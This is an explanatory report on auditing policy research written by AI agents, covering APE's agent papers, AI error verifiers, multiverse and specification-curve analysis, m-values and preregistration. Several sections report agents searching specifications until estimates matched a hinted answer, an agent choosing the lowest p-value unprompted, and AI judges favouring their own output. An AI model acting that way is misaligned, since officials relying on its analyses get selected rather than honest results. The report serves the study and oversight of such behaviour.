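The largest collection of agent-written policy research comes from the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project, or APE, at the University of Zurich. Between January and April 2026 it generated 1,000 papers that estimate the effects of taxes, subsidies, laws and regulations around the world. The agents download public data through programming interfaces, run the statistical analysis and write the manuscript. The project publishes the papers along with their code, earlier versions and failed attempts, so an auditor can see some of the work that a human author would have left unpublished.

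*Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) describes how APE ranks the papers. In each match, a small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, reads two papers and picks the better one. Some of the papers are human-written ones from top economics journals. The project turns the wins and losses into ratings, and its main ranking subtracts a penalty for uncertainty so that a paper can't reach the top through a few lucky matches. In April, the 41 human papers had an average Elo rating of 1,743, compared with 1,263 for the 981 AI papers. On the standard Elo scale, a gap of 480 points means the weaker side wins about 6% of the time.

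The judge's instructions reward a credible research design even when the result is null, and penalise papers that fail their own checks. An agent that responded to this incentive would have less reason to search for statistically significant results than an economist seeking a publication. No ministry wanted a particular answer from APE's agents, either. The project therefore provides good evidence about agents' mistakes, but poor evidence about how agents behave when somebody wants a particular result.

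Zampa also found that AI papers scored higher on topics with a large existing literature, while human papers did not. The judge may score familiar topics higher, and 41 human papers are too few to rule that out. If the pattern is real, agents will be weakest on unusual policies, where an official has the fewest other studies to compare with the agent's report.

### Looking for p-hacking in APE

The economist Scott Cunningham analysed 651 of the APE papers in March 2026 to examine whether their authors p-hack. According to the part of his post in Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35*, he collected the papers with Claude Code and sent them to an OpenAI model, which classified each paper's methods and presentation. Most of the papers used difference-in-differences.

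The post reported a spike in t-statistics at 2, which looked like p-hacking. A reader's question led Cunningham to find that the spike came from dividing rounded coefficients by rounded standard errors, the same problem that Kranz and Pütz had found in papers written by people. According to Personal Learnings' *Scott's Mixtape*, a set of summaries of Cunningham's newsletter, dropping the values of exactly 2 reduced the bunching ratio from 1.52 to 1.02, where 1 means no excess. Cunningham retracted the claim within days.

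The corrected ratio is decent evidence that the APE agents did not routinely adjust results that narrowly missed the significance threshold until they passed it. The agents may still have searched for results in ways that cause no bunching, and Cunningham's other work gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. In a separate experiment, 300 Claude agents estimated the effect of minimum wages on employment after prompts that hinted at different answers. Agents given the negative hint tended to switch to a regression with state and year effects, which can mislead when states raise their minimum wages at different times. They also extended the data to cover federal increases and replaced a yes-or-no measure of the policy with the size of the increase. These choices moved the estimates in the direction of the hint.

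Cunningham saw this in the logs that Claude Code saves. Agents fitted a model, got an estimate that did not match the hint, and switched to another model.

### Counting errors in agent and human papers

Olaf Willner and David Yanagizawa-Drott, who work on APE, ran a verifier, an AI system that checks a finished analysis for errors, on all 1,000 papers. According to The Economist, it found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842. Some of these errors invalidated the paper's main result.

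Most of the 842 are probably not false alarms. Suppose the verifier flags 99% of papers with a severe error but also wrongly flags half of the papers without one. About 70% of the APE papers would still contain a severe error.

The Economist wanted a comparison with research written by people, so it worked with Refine, a company that sells AI checks of research papers. Refine randomly picked 100 papers that the five leading economics journals had accepted in the first nine months of 2026.

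| | APE papers | Journal papers |
|---|---|---|
| Papers checked | 1,000 | 100 |
| Earlier screening | none by journal referees | accepted by a top-five journal |
| Checker | one AI verifier | several AI models, then a human reviewer for serious errors |
| Result | 842 with a severe error | about 10 with a grave error |

The audits found serious errors eight times as often in agents' papers as in people's, but The Economist warns that the two exercises are not directly comparable. The checkers differed, and nobody has shown that a "severe" error in one would count as a "grave" error in the other. The human reviewer could throw out false alarms about the journal papers. Journals also reject most submissions and require revisions to the rest, while APE kept almost everything. Unrefereed working papers would be a fairer comparison, and a random sample of ministry reports would be more useful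 still. The best test would mix agent and human papers, hide who wrote them and give them all to the same checker.

People may not have done all the work on the journal papers. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *How do we know if writing is AI?*, ran economics papers through a commercial detector and found AI writing in roughly a quarter of recent National Bureau of Economic Research working papers. An author can use AI for the prose and not for the analysis, or the reverse, so this finding makes the comparison between people and agents less clear but doesn't show by how much.

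Refine's checks raised 4,158 issues in the 100 papers, or about 42 per paper, and most were matters of interpretation or inconsistencies between the tables and the text. The company has an interest in finding problems. According to Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026), its co-founder Ben Golub said earlier in the year that Refine had found problems in at least a third of papers already refereed at top journals. Several of the top five journals were already trying the tool. A ministry reviewer with a deadline can use a list of 42 issues only if the one that changes the answer is near the top.

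### Formulaic papers from an American health survey

The audits so far look at papers one by one. *Explosion of formulaic research articles* (Suchak and colleagues, 2025) instead examined many authors' use of one dataset, the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), an American government survey with free public data on thousands of health measures. It found 341 papers from the previous decade that linked a single factor, such as a nutrient or a blood marker, to a single condition. The number averaged four a year from 2014 to 2021, then rose to 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

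Some of these papers used only certain survey years or groups of people without giving a reason. This is a sign of selection that outsiders can check, because the rest of the data was freely available. Suchak and colleagues also corrected the p-values in 28 papers on depression for the number of associations tested across all of them, and only 13 of the associations remained significant. This could be the collective p-hacking that Brookings warned about, which can happen even if no single author searched for significant results.

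The study by Suchak and colleagues is good evidence of mass-produced analysis but only circumstantial evidence of AI's part in it. They suspect that paper mills, businesses that produce manuscripts for sale, are using AI to fill in a template, and the timing broadly fits. But they inferred this from the number of papers and their similarity, with no record of how anyone had written them. The increase also began in 2022, and papers published before ChatGPT came out at the end of that November cannot have used it. People could produce such papers by hand with a template and a statistics package, and the data ends before coding agents became common.

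### Verifying the verifiers

The quality of an automated audit depends on its verifier. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) built a benchmark to measure how well verifiers work. They first wrote a codebook, the Classification of Research Errors and Defects (CRED), which sorts the errors that a policy evaluation can contain. The benchmark uses papers with planted errors, so the errors are known in advance. Detection recall is the share of these errors that a verifier finds.

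Recall has improved quickly. The first reasoning models found around 30% of the errors. About eighteen months later, in February 2026, the best models found about 83%, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol became the first to reach 99%. The lowest cost of reaching 50% recall also fell by a factor of about 90 over a year. An agency can now afford to run a verifier on every model it commissions, and it would be hard to justify not doing so.

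The 99% recall applies to papers with one planted error. Recall falls when a paper contains several, which is more realistic because the verifier found no error-free paper in APE. Even if recall stayed at 99%, a verifier that finds each error independently would miss at least one of ten errors about 10% of the time. At the February recall level, it would miss at least one 84% of the time.

An official also needs to know a verifier's precision, the share of its objections that are valid, because a verifier could find every error by objecting to every sentence. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested precision with expert help, but for an older model, Codex 5.5, which led on recall when they chose it. The 99% recall figure therefore has no matching precision figure.

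Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found the verifier's confidence scores too poorly calibrated for an agency to use them to decide which verdicts a person should check. If a verifier were right 95% of the time when it claimed 95% confidence, an agency with limited staff could accept those verdicts and send only the doubtful ones to a person. For now, an agency should choose reports for human review by how much depends on them, and add a random sample of those that passed verification.

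Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones, because someone has to think of an error to plant it, and the errors that get past authors and referees are often ones that nobody thought of. The economist Alexis Akira Toda asked several AI models to check four published papers in economic theory, each containing an error that Toda had helped to identify or correct. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026), no model located a true error without substantial human guidance, although ChatGPT Pro sometimes produced a counterexample or a corrected proof. Four papers are a tiny sample, and a flaw in a proof is different from a wrong merge of two datasets. Toda's experiments also predate Codex 5.6 Sol.

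An AI judge's verdict may also depend on who wrote the analysis. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) tested models on tasks from Epoch's own research and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. This preference evidently has limits, because APE's AI judge ranked the human papers far above the AI ones. The preference is still a good reason to have a different company's model check an agent's report, and not to let an agent decide whether its own draft improves on an economist's.

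### Why a verifier can miss a selection

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott don't claim that CRED covers every possible error, and they report recall only for errors within its categories. They illustrate a verifier's job with the claims that an analyst downloaded certain census data, ran a certain regression and got an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. A verifier with the data and code can check each of these claims, but all of them can be true even if the analyst ran a hundred regressions and chose which one to report.

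Adding selective reporting to the codebook would not be enough to fix this. To plant a case of it in a benchmark paper, researchers would fit 100 defensible specifications, replace the original regression with the most extreme one, and update the tables and text to match. The new paper would contain no false numbers, so a verifier that saw only the paper and the final code would have to guess whether the result had been selected, however good its recall on other errors. With the other 99 results, the verifier could check.

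Cunningham's audit of statistical software shows that the hidden choice can be as small as which package an analyst uses. The audit applied the same difference-in-differences method, with the same settings and data, in six packages. The estimates ranged from 0 to 2.38, mostly because the packages handled control variables differently. An analyst could try all six and report the estimate she liked. A good verifier might warn that the estimate was numerically fragile, but it could confirm that the code ran correctly and matched the table without detecting that she had tried five other packages.

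Some kinds of selective reporting leave evidence in the files. The methods section may list four outcomes while the tables show three, the code may fit regressions that never appear in the report, or a script may drop a state without explanation. A verifier can find these discrepancies if asked to look for them, and an agency could make that a standard request. An analyst who tidies the files, or an agent told to clean up its folder before submitting, would leave none of these discrepancies behind. Miao and colleagues' AI reviewer, which passed most of the persona-driven reports, had even less evidence to work with.

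## Comparing a result with the analyses that could have been reported

An overseer with the data can run the analyses that a report leaves out and see where the reported result falls among the others. Researchers have done this by hand for years, and agents have made it cheap enough for a ministry to do routinely.

### Running all the defensible analyses

In a multiverse analysis, researchers run all the defensible specifications, or a large sample of them, and show every result. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) introduced the method and illustrated it with a published psychology study, which had reported that fertile women were less religious if they were single and more religious if in a relationship, with a p-value of 0.012.

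Steegen and her co-authors first listed five points at which the original researchers could have processed the data differently. There were five ways to define the fertile days, two ways to estimate when a woman's next period would start, three ways to classify women who were dating, three options for one exclusion rule, and two for another. Where possible, they took the options from the original researchers' other papers. This gave 180 combinations, but 60 were inconsistent. Some, for example, used one measure of cycle length to exclude women and another to predict their next period. They ran the original test on the other 120.

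Seven of the 120 versions, including the published one, gave a significant result. That is 6%, about what one would expect if there were no effect.

In a second study by the same researchers, 42% of 210 versions of the analysis were significant. Whether a version was significant depended mostly on how the analyst defined fertile days and whether women who were dating counted as single. Knowing this helps a reviewer see which choices to argue about, and it can also show how to improve the data. For example, a clearer survey question about relationships would have cut the first study's 120 versions to 40.

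Steegen et al. say that a multiverse analysis is not a formal test for selective reporting, and that deciding which options are reasonable takes judgement. Their example shows that the published result was fragile, but it doesn't show whether the original researchers tried any of the other 119 versions.

### The specification curve and its test against shuffled data

A specification curve plots the results of many specifications in order of size and shows the choices behind each. *Specification Curve Analysis*, a guide to the method that Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson developed, describes three steps: listing the valid specifications, plotting their results, and testing whether the results as a whole are consistent with no effect.

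For the minimum-wage study, the plot would order the estimates from the largest job loss to the largest gain, with marks under each one showing its outcome, sample and controls. If the estimates from samples of teenagers are all at one end, a reader can see that the choice of sample affects the result.

The test is harder because the specifications share data. Suppose 30 of the 120 show a significant job loss. If they were independent and the wage rise had no effect, we would expect only about three. But a single chance pattern in the data can make many of them significant at once. In the simple model of correlated results with r = 0.8, if the true effect is zero, at least a quarter of a large set of specifications will show a significant job loss about 3% of the time.

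Nobody knows the real correlation in advance, so the analyst measures its effect by shuffling the data, the approach given in the *Specification curve analysis (SCA) tutorial* (2019). For the minimum wage, the steps would be:

1. Shuffle the wage histories among the states, so that each state keeps its own employment data but gets another state's minimum wage.
2. Run all 120 specifications on the shuffled data and count the significant job losses.
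3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Find the share of shuffles that produced at least 30 significant job losses.

If 60 of the 1,000 shuffles produced at least as many significant estimates as the real data, the p-value for the whole curve is 0.06. Shuffling breaks the link between the policy and employment but leaves the specifications about as correlated as before, so the analyst doesn't need to correct for that correlation separately. She can also use the median estimate instead of the count. A worked example on R-universe, which hosts add-ons for the statistics program R, uses resampling to test both. Half of its 16 specifications had a significant effect in the predicted direction, and both that share and the median would have been very unlikely if every true effect were zero.

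This test gives the same answer whichever of the 120 specifications the analyst reported, so she gains nothing by picking the best one. But the shuffle has to be realistic. If neighbouring states tend to raise their minimum wages together, a shuffle that ignores this can make an ordinary result look unusual.

### Which specifications belong on the curve

The analyst can still influence the test by choosing which specifications to include. According to the *Specification curve analysis (SCA) tutorial*, a specification should be included only if it is consistent with the theory, statistically valid and not redundant. Without this rule, an analyst who wants a null result could add 120 regressions on a sample too small to detect anything. The share of regressions showing significant job losses would fall from 25% to about 13%, with no new evidence about the minimum wage. Redundant specifications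 can also distort the share, because near-copies of a regression count the same result more than once.

The rule excludes plainly bad analyses but leaves many disputable ones. *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026), a guide to multiverse analysis, notes that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely have strong theoretical grounds. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (Heyman, Pronizius and colleagues, 2025) points out that an analyst can still add or omit options selectively, and proposes that a larger group of researchers decide which options to include. A ministry could do this on a small scale by asking two or three outside economists to review the options before anyone runs the analyses.

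### One number for how unusual a result is

Miao and colleagues reduce the comparison to a single number, the m-value. Let t₀ be the reported result, and let T be the result of an analysis drawn at random from a reference set of defensible analyses of the same data. Then

m = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀)}

If an agency has 1,000 logged analyses and 12 of them gave results at least as high as the reported one, the share in that tail is 0.012 and m is 0.024. The share is doubled because the reported result could instead have been unusually low, as in a two-sided p-value.

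A p-value describes how much a result could vary across samples under the same analysis, while an m-value describes how much it could vary across analyses of the same data. A result can therefore have a tiny p-value even if hardly any other defensible analysis would produce it. The m-value can also flag a suspicious null result, which a test for bunching at the significance threshold cannot. If nearly all the other analyses show clear job losses, an estimate near zero lies in the upper tail of their distribution.

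Miao and colleagues prove that if the reported analysis is a random draw from the reference set, its m-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agency that commissions 100 models a year should therefore expect about five to have m-values below 0.05, even if nobody chooses which analysis to report based on its result.

The m-value also has a margin of error. With 1,000 independent analyses, an m-value of 0.024 has a standard error of about 0.007. But analyses from the same agent run resemble one another, and if all 12 high results came from one run, a new batch of runs might contain none. To allow for this, Miao and colleagues resample whole runs when they calculate the m-value's uncertainty.

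### Building the reference set with agents

Human analysts seldom record the specifications they drop, so until recently a reference set was hard to get. Miao and colleagues propose a method, Agentic Bootstrap, in which agents generate one. They demonstrated it on whether immigration reduces support for welfare programmes, using the same setup as their experiment with opposing personas.

A language model wrote three personas, two with opposing beliefs and one neutral. The opposing beliefs make the agents explore analyses that a neutral agent might never try. Twenty agents used each persona, and each agent fitted 100 specifications. The researchers kept every specification, including those the agents had dropped. After the same repairs and AI review as in that experiment, 4,392 of the roughly 6,000 specifications remained. The 60 runs cost about $100 in total.

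In 71% of the remaining specifications, more immigration was associated with less support for welfare. In the median estimate, support fell by 0.17 percentage points for each one-point rise in the immigrant share. The middle 95% of Z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so an analyst could report either a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one from the same data. The middle 95% of estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as an average analysis's 95% confidence interval.

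The choice of immigration measure mattered most. Using the stock of foreign-born residents cut the odds of a positive estimate to about a ninth, while using the yearly flow raised them about fivefold. A statistical model could predict the sign of an estimate quite well from the full description of its specification. An analyst who had learned these patterns could therefore choose a design likely to give the sign she wanted, without running any of the alternatives.

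Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 specifications from 42 human teams. If these had been random draws from the agents' analyses, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05 and 1% below 0.01. The actual shares were 13.5% and 1.8%. Among the statistically significant human results, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 17% of the agents' significant results. The researchers consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. When they rebuilt the reference set with a different company's agents, 93% of the human m-values stayed on the same side of 0.05, so the finding doesn't depend much on the choice between those two models.

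### What else can make an m-value small

There are several other explanations for the excess of small m-values. One is that the human analysts' standard errors may be too small, which would inflate the Z-statistics on which the m-values were based. An AI agent had corrected the inference in the reference analyses, but Miao and colleagues don't describe a similar correction for the human analyses. The data cover about 152,000 survey respondents but only about 107 combinations of country and year, and immigration is the same for everyone within a combination. An analyst who treats the respondents as independent gets a standard error that is much too small. If her standard error is half what it should be, a Z of −2.7 becomes −5.4, just outside the agents' range, even though her estimate is the same.

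One human result had a Z of −12.2 and an m-value of 0.03. A Z that large is hard to believe with so few countries and years, so a standard error that is too small looks like a better explanation than selection. An m-value of 0.03 means that about 1.5% of the agents' analyses had a Z at least as low, which suggests the repair missed some errors of the same kind.

The agents may also have explored less widely than people do. About 80% of the human specifications used a type of statistical model that also appeared in the reference set. The other 20% or so is a larger share than the 13.5% with small m-values, so in principle every flagged result could come from a type of model the agents never tried. Huang and colleagues found in their finance experiment that AI runs mostly lacked the extreme estimates some human teams produced, so some honest human teams would look extreme when compared with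 agents like those.

The 897 specifications are also an unusual sample for studying selective reporting, because the teams reported about 21 each and had little to gain from any particular answer. A ministry's report usually has one headline estimate. Miao and colleagues also treated the 897 as independent draws in their statistical tests on the m-values. Since specifications from the same team tend to be alike, those tests overstate how certain the excess is.

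A result can also be unusual because it comes from a better method than the rest. When states raise their minimum wages in different years, the standard regression with state and year effects partly compares states that are raising theirs with states that already have, which can bias the estimate. Newer methods avoid this comparison. If 980 of 1,000 logged analyses used the standard regression and 20 used a newer method, those 20 estimates might all lie in the tail of the distribution and be closer to the truth.

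An overseer should therefore treat a small m-value as a reason to find out which choices made the result unusual and judge those choices on their merits. It would be unfair to accuse an analyst of p-hacking based on the m-value alone.

### How much searching an m-value can catch

A simple calculation shows what the m-value could detect under ideal conditions. In this calculation, the analyst draws some analyses at random from the overseer's reference set and reports the highest result.

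| Analyses tried | Chance that m is below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 20 | 40% |
| 100 | 92% |

The m-value is better suited to agents than to people because it would detect most agents that fit 100 specifications and keep the highest result, but would miss most analysts who tried only five.

These odds apply only if the analyst wants the most extreme result. An analyst who knows about the test can spend $100 on her own reference set and report the most favourable result that still looks normal. On the immigration question, she could report a Z of either 2.5 or −5 and keep m above 0.05. She has the most room to choose on questions where defensible analyses disagree most, which are also the questions where selection can change the policy advice.

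The m-value also cannot reveal an error that every analysis shares. If all 120 regressions omit the same cause of job growth, the reported estimate could be exactly in the middle of them, with an m-value of 1, and still be wrong.

### Screening the forks before any estimate exists

Miao and colleagues collected whatever analyses their agents happened to run. The agentic multiverse analysis that Gao and Xiao designed starts from a list of forks instead. An agent first reproduces the published estimate. Four others then do the main work:

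- a brainstorming agent lists every plausible option at every fork, including options it suspects are wrong
- a validation agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid, and decides how to calculate the p-values
- an implementation agent writes and runs the code for the chosen grid of options
- a review agent checks that code and can block the results until the implementation agent fixes it

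The validation agent finishes before the implementation agent produces any estimates, so it can't exclude an option because of the estimate that option would give. Across ten papers, the review found five errors serious enough to make results untrustworthy and about 40 other major problems. In one case, an agent had labelled an invalid shuffling procedure as a proper randomisation test.

Gao and Xiao applied this to ten anonymized papers from a leading management journal. The brainstorming agents proposed 1,857 options, the validation agents rated 281 invalid, and the final grids produced 1,755 estimates. The median cost was $56 per paper. Gao and Xiao count a conclusion as surviving in a specification if the estimate has the published sign and a p-value below 0.05 under the method fixed in advance. The table shows six of the papers.

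| Paper | Specifications | Published sign | Conclusion survives | What mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | definition of the outcome |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | how to group the data for standard errors |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | comparisons with places already under the policy |
| F, main result | 96 | 100% | 67% | functional form |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% | method for the p-value |
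| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | an apparent effect before the event |

Across all ten, survival ranged from 0% to 78%. Estimates usually kept the published direction but often lost statistical significance. Paper C is typical. It calculated standard errors for units smaller than the areas in which the policy applied, which made the data look more informative than they were. Correcting this raised the p-value of its own specification from below 0.001 to 0.15, though the median estimate across the grid was about 1.2 times the published one.

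A low survival rate is therefore poor evidence of selection. If every specification has a 50% chance of detecting a real effect, the conclusion will survive in about half of them on average, even if nobody searched for a favorable one. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that the survival rate does not separate low power from sensitivity to analysis choices, and that it counts each specification once, however similar it is to the others.

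A result that holds up in most specifications can also be misleading. In Paper J, 91 specifications supported the conclusion, but 90 of them also showed an "effect" on an outcome measured before the event that supposedly caused it. A multiverse analysis alone would have made this bias look like robustness. Alongside any specification curve, an overseer should ask for at least one placebo test like this, where the true effect is known to be zero.

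Some details came closer to showing selective reporting. In one paper, the authors had tried several versions of the sample, and only the published one gave a significant result. In another, the authors left out a null result that they had reported in an earlier public draft. Five papers explicitly claimed robustness that their own data contradicted. Gao and Xiao say that none of this proves intent, since authors may drop an analysis during peer review or for lack of space. Ten papers from one journal also can't show how common such problems are, especially since the researchers chose three of them while building the system and two others because of their subject.

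### Who draws the analysis space

Gao and Xiao also had an OpenAI model repeat the whole procedure on all ten papers. The model reached the same overall reading on six, and the table shows three of the other four.

| Paper | Survival, original run | Survival, OpenAI model | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, main outcome | 78% | 0% | method for the p-value |
| H | 0% | 38% | method for the p-value |
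| I | 10% | 46% | a control for diverging trends |

On Paper I, the OpenAI model never proposed the trend control that the original run had included in every specification. On Papers D and H, the two models disagreed about which p-value was right for the design. When the researchers asked a third, newer model about Paper D, it answered that no available method would give an informative p-value.

Deciding on a method in advance prevents anyone from choosing it for its result, but other methods may still be defensible. A ministry could also commission several multiverse analyses and publish the most favourable. This would still be specification search, though the result would look more impressive. To prevent this, someone outside the ministry could choose the models and prompts, pool the options that the models propose, and publish every run.

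The m-value has the same weakness, because it depends on how often each choice appears in the reference set. In the example with 1,000 logged analyses, suppose 200 study restaurant workers, and 11 of the 12 highest results come from those 200. The m-value is 0.024. If the overseer thinks the restaurant analyses should get half the total weight instead of a fifth, the m-value rises to 0.056. Neither weighting is obviously right, so she should report how much the m-value changes between them.

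Researchers who list the forks in an analysis can miss some. The agents of Miao and colleagues varied seven kinds of choice named in their prompt. *ForkSCOPE* instead identifies forks from finished code. A language model extracts each decision from the scripts, groups decisions that do the same thing, and treats two options as alternatives if one analyst could not sensibly use both in the same script. This produced 317 forks from 204 agent analyses and 19 human analyses of the football data. Of the decision points that the most analyses reached, 60% had no counterpart in the list that Bertran and colleagues had drawn up for the same question.

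A reviewer would not need to examine all 317 forks. Only 17 were both common and seriously contested, meaning that at least a quarter of the analyses reached them and that those analyses split over the options. The rarer forks are also less certain, since repeated runs on identical input found between 281 and 317 forks. But every fork that more than ten analyses had reached appeared in both of two independent builds.

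Even this longer list explained only part of the disagreement. In an additive model tested on held-out analyses, choices at 36 forks accounted for 29% of the variation in verdicts and 8% of the variation in the estimated effect. Some of the remainder may come from combinations of choices, which an additive model misses. The result comes from a single dataset and one Claude model's analyses, so a list of forks may explain more of the disagreement on other questions.

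The *ForkSCOPE* software shows which forks account for differences in the results but hides the direction in which each option moves them, and any overseer could do the same. A reviewer can then decide whether to include teenagers or restaurant workers without knowing which choice would produce the result the minister wants.

### Testing an agent on data with nothing to find

If agents build the reference set, the overseer also needs to know whether those agents can tell a real pattern from noise. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) tests this by running the same agent many times on real data and on data with every column shuffled separately. The agent, GPT-5.2-Codex, answers a yes-or-no question with a number from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes).

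In both sets of runs, the researchers also make changes that shouldn't affect a competent analyst. They add irrelevant columns, hide or swap the variable names, or begin the question by stating a strong belief that the answer is yes or no. They then require the agent's average answer on the real data to be reliably above 50, and its answers on the real and shuffled data to overlap by less than 20%.

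After 100 runs of each kind on each of 11 datasets, five datasets passed both checks, five failed both, and one passed only one. That one, on student–teacher ratios in schools, shows why both checks are necessary. The agent's average answer on it was 55.8, slightly more positive than its 53.5 on a mortgage-lending dataset. But its answers on the real and shuffled school data overlapped by 28%, compared with 10% for the mortgage data. An official who ran the agent once could have received a yes on any of the 11 datasets.

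The agent sometimes reported a strong relationship even in shuffled data. In some of these runs it had misunderstood statistical significance. In others it had engaged in specification search, trying several tests and relying on the one with the lowest p-value, even though nobody had asked it for a particular answer.

Asking an agent to judge a result's robustness was a poor substitute for rerunning the analysis. Rewolinski and colleagues had a supervising agent read each analysis and predict how often a rerun would give a more positive answer. Its predictions correlated with the actual frequency at 0.34 on real data and only 0.18 on shuffled data.

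Passing both checks is only a minimum requirement. Shuffling the columns destroys misleading associations along with causal ones, so a minimum-wage regression that mixes the policy's effect with that of a regional boom would still pass. When the researchers replaced the shuffled data with data containing a very weak real signal, the football and mortgage datasets stopped passing. The checks are also designed for positive findings. If a ministry hopes for a finding of no effect, the overseer should instead add a job loss of known size to the data and see whether the agent finds it.

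### What a calibrated simulation would need

All of these demonstrations analyse fixed datasets, mostly with regressions, and Gao and Xiao's procedure stops if a paper relies only on simulation. The m-value would be easy to apply to simulations, because T can be any number, including a projected peak in hospital beds, but the reference set is harder to build.

The comparison would have to vary the structure of the model, the sources for its parameters, the data it has to match, the weeks it covers and the baseline it is compared with. The analyst would refit the model for each combination of these choices and keep only the versions that match past data about as well as the reported one, by a standard fixed in advance.

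Many of these choices are continuous, so the overseer must also decide how often each value should appear. In the epidemic with early growth of 0.2 a day, every infectious period from 3 to 12 days fits the case counts equally well. Suppose a report assumes 3.2 days and concludes that a 39% cut in transmission would stop the growth. If the reference set spreads infectious periods evenly between 3 and 12 days, the report's m-value is 0.04. If it spreads recovery rates evenly between the corresponding limits, the m-value is 0.17. Both methods seem neutral, but only the first flags the report. It would be better to draw the values from published estimates, weighted by their quality, and to have someone outside the modelling team set the weights before the policy is run.

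Computing time may limit the number of versions, but a few hundred could be enough. With 400 independent versions, an m-value of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.016, which is accurate enough to distinguish a typical answer from an extreme one. At least some versions should come from a structurally different model. For example, varying the parameters of only one of Imperial's two lockdown models would have hidden how much the answer depended on which model was used.

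Shuffling daily hospital admissions would destroy the epidemic curve, so the overseer needs a replacement for the test against shuffled data. She could simulate outbreaks in which closing schools has no effect, have agents calibrate models to them, and record the size of the effect they report. She could then tell other agents which answer the ministry wants. The share of their models with small m-values would measure how much motivated calibration the method can catch.

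## Preregistration, search logs and official rules

Comparing a result with those of other defensible analyses shows how unusual it is, but not how the analyst arrived at it. To find that out, an overseer can require the analyst to commit to a specification before seeing any results, or automatically log every specification the analyst tries. Economists and psychologists have used the first method, preregistration, for more than a decade, so there is evidence on how well it works with people.

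### What preregistration did among people

A preregistration is a dated, public analysis plan that the researcher fixes before knowing the results. Preregistrations vary widely in detail. An entry in the American Economic Association's registry of randomised trials can be a few lines on the question, the main outcome and the sample size. A pre-analysis plan is a longer document that specifies the regressions.

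Abel Brodeur, Nikolai Cook, Jonathan Hartley and Anthony Heyes (2024) collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals for *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*. Registration alone made no meaningful difference to the distribution of test statistics, but trials with a complete pre-analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking. Registration alone might do so little because a short entry can leave many specifications open. In the minimum-wage study, an entry that lists the effect on employment as the outcome allows all 120 specifications, and one that lists hours worked by teenagers still allows 10. The comparison wasn't an experiment, though, and researchers who write detailed plans may have been careful anyway.

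Many pre-analysis plans are vague, and researchers don't always follow them. For *Pre-Analysis Plans: An Early Stocktaking* (2023), George Ofosu and Daniel Posner read 195 plans from 2011 to 2016. About two thirds gave the exact statistical model, and fewer than two fifths explained how the researchers would calculate standard errors. Ofosu and Posner could compare 93 of the plans with a finished paper. About two fifths of these papers left out at least one of the plan's main hypotheses, and nearly a fifth tested hypotheses that were not in the plan, usually without disclosure.

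Registered reports are stricter than preregistration alone, because a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the paper before anyone knows the results. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. The gap reflects both less p-hacking and less publication bias, and researchers may also choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt. A ministry could copy the most useful part by promising, before it sees a model's results, to publish them.

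The evidence on ordinary preregistration is mixed. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* describes early evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results. But when Olmo van den Akker and colleagues (2024) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered, they found neither difference, though the preregistered studies had larger samples.

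One reason may be that hardly anyone checks the preregistration. Hullman cites an analysis of 201 articles in PLOS journals, in which only 5% of reviewers mentioned opening it, though others may have opened it without saying so. This weakness at least looks fixable, because an AI verifier could compare every line of a plan with the finished report for very little money.

### Why it fits observational data badly

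When economists register a randomised trial, the data do not exist yet. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, point out that the protection preregistration offers depends critically on this. Most policy work uses data that have existed for years. An analyst can download the payroll records, fit all 120 minimum-wage regressions, write a plan for the one she likes and register it the same day. The date on the plan would be genuine, and readers would trust the result more than if she had registered nothing.

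Honest analysts face a milder version of the problem. Anyone who studies the minimum wage already knows roughly what earlier researchers found in these data, and which specifications produced which results. An agent may have been trained on the same papers.

Preregistration can still work if new data are on the way. David Neumark (2001) committed to a detailed set of minimum-wage regressions before the American government released the data on the federal increases of 1996 and 1997. The data were too few to show many significant effects, but they pointed towards job losses among younger, less-skilled workers. A ministry could do the same before each new release of its labour survey, if the policy decision can wait for the data.

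For a simulation, the modeller would register the sources of the parameters, the calibration targets and how closely the model must fit them before simulating the policy. This is meant to stop her from choosing an infectious period after seeing what it implies for school closures. But an epidemic model can run in seconds on a laptop, so the agency can't tell whether she ran it before registering.

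### Searching first and registering afterwards

An analyst can privately try many specifications and then preregister the one she likes. This used to take weeks, but with agents as fast as Miao and colleagues', she can try 100 specifications in a morning.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* takes on this problem for studies that use agents as experimental subjects. Its template fixes much more than a traditional plan does:

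- the exact model version and its settings, including randomness and limits on computing
- the complete text of every prompt
- the rules for retrying or excluding a failed response
- the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it

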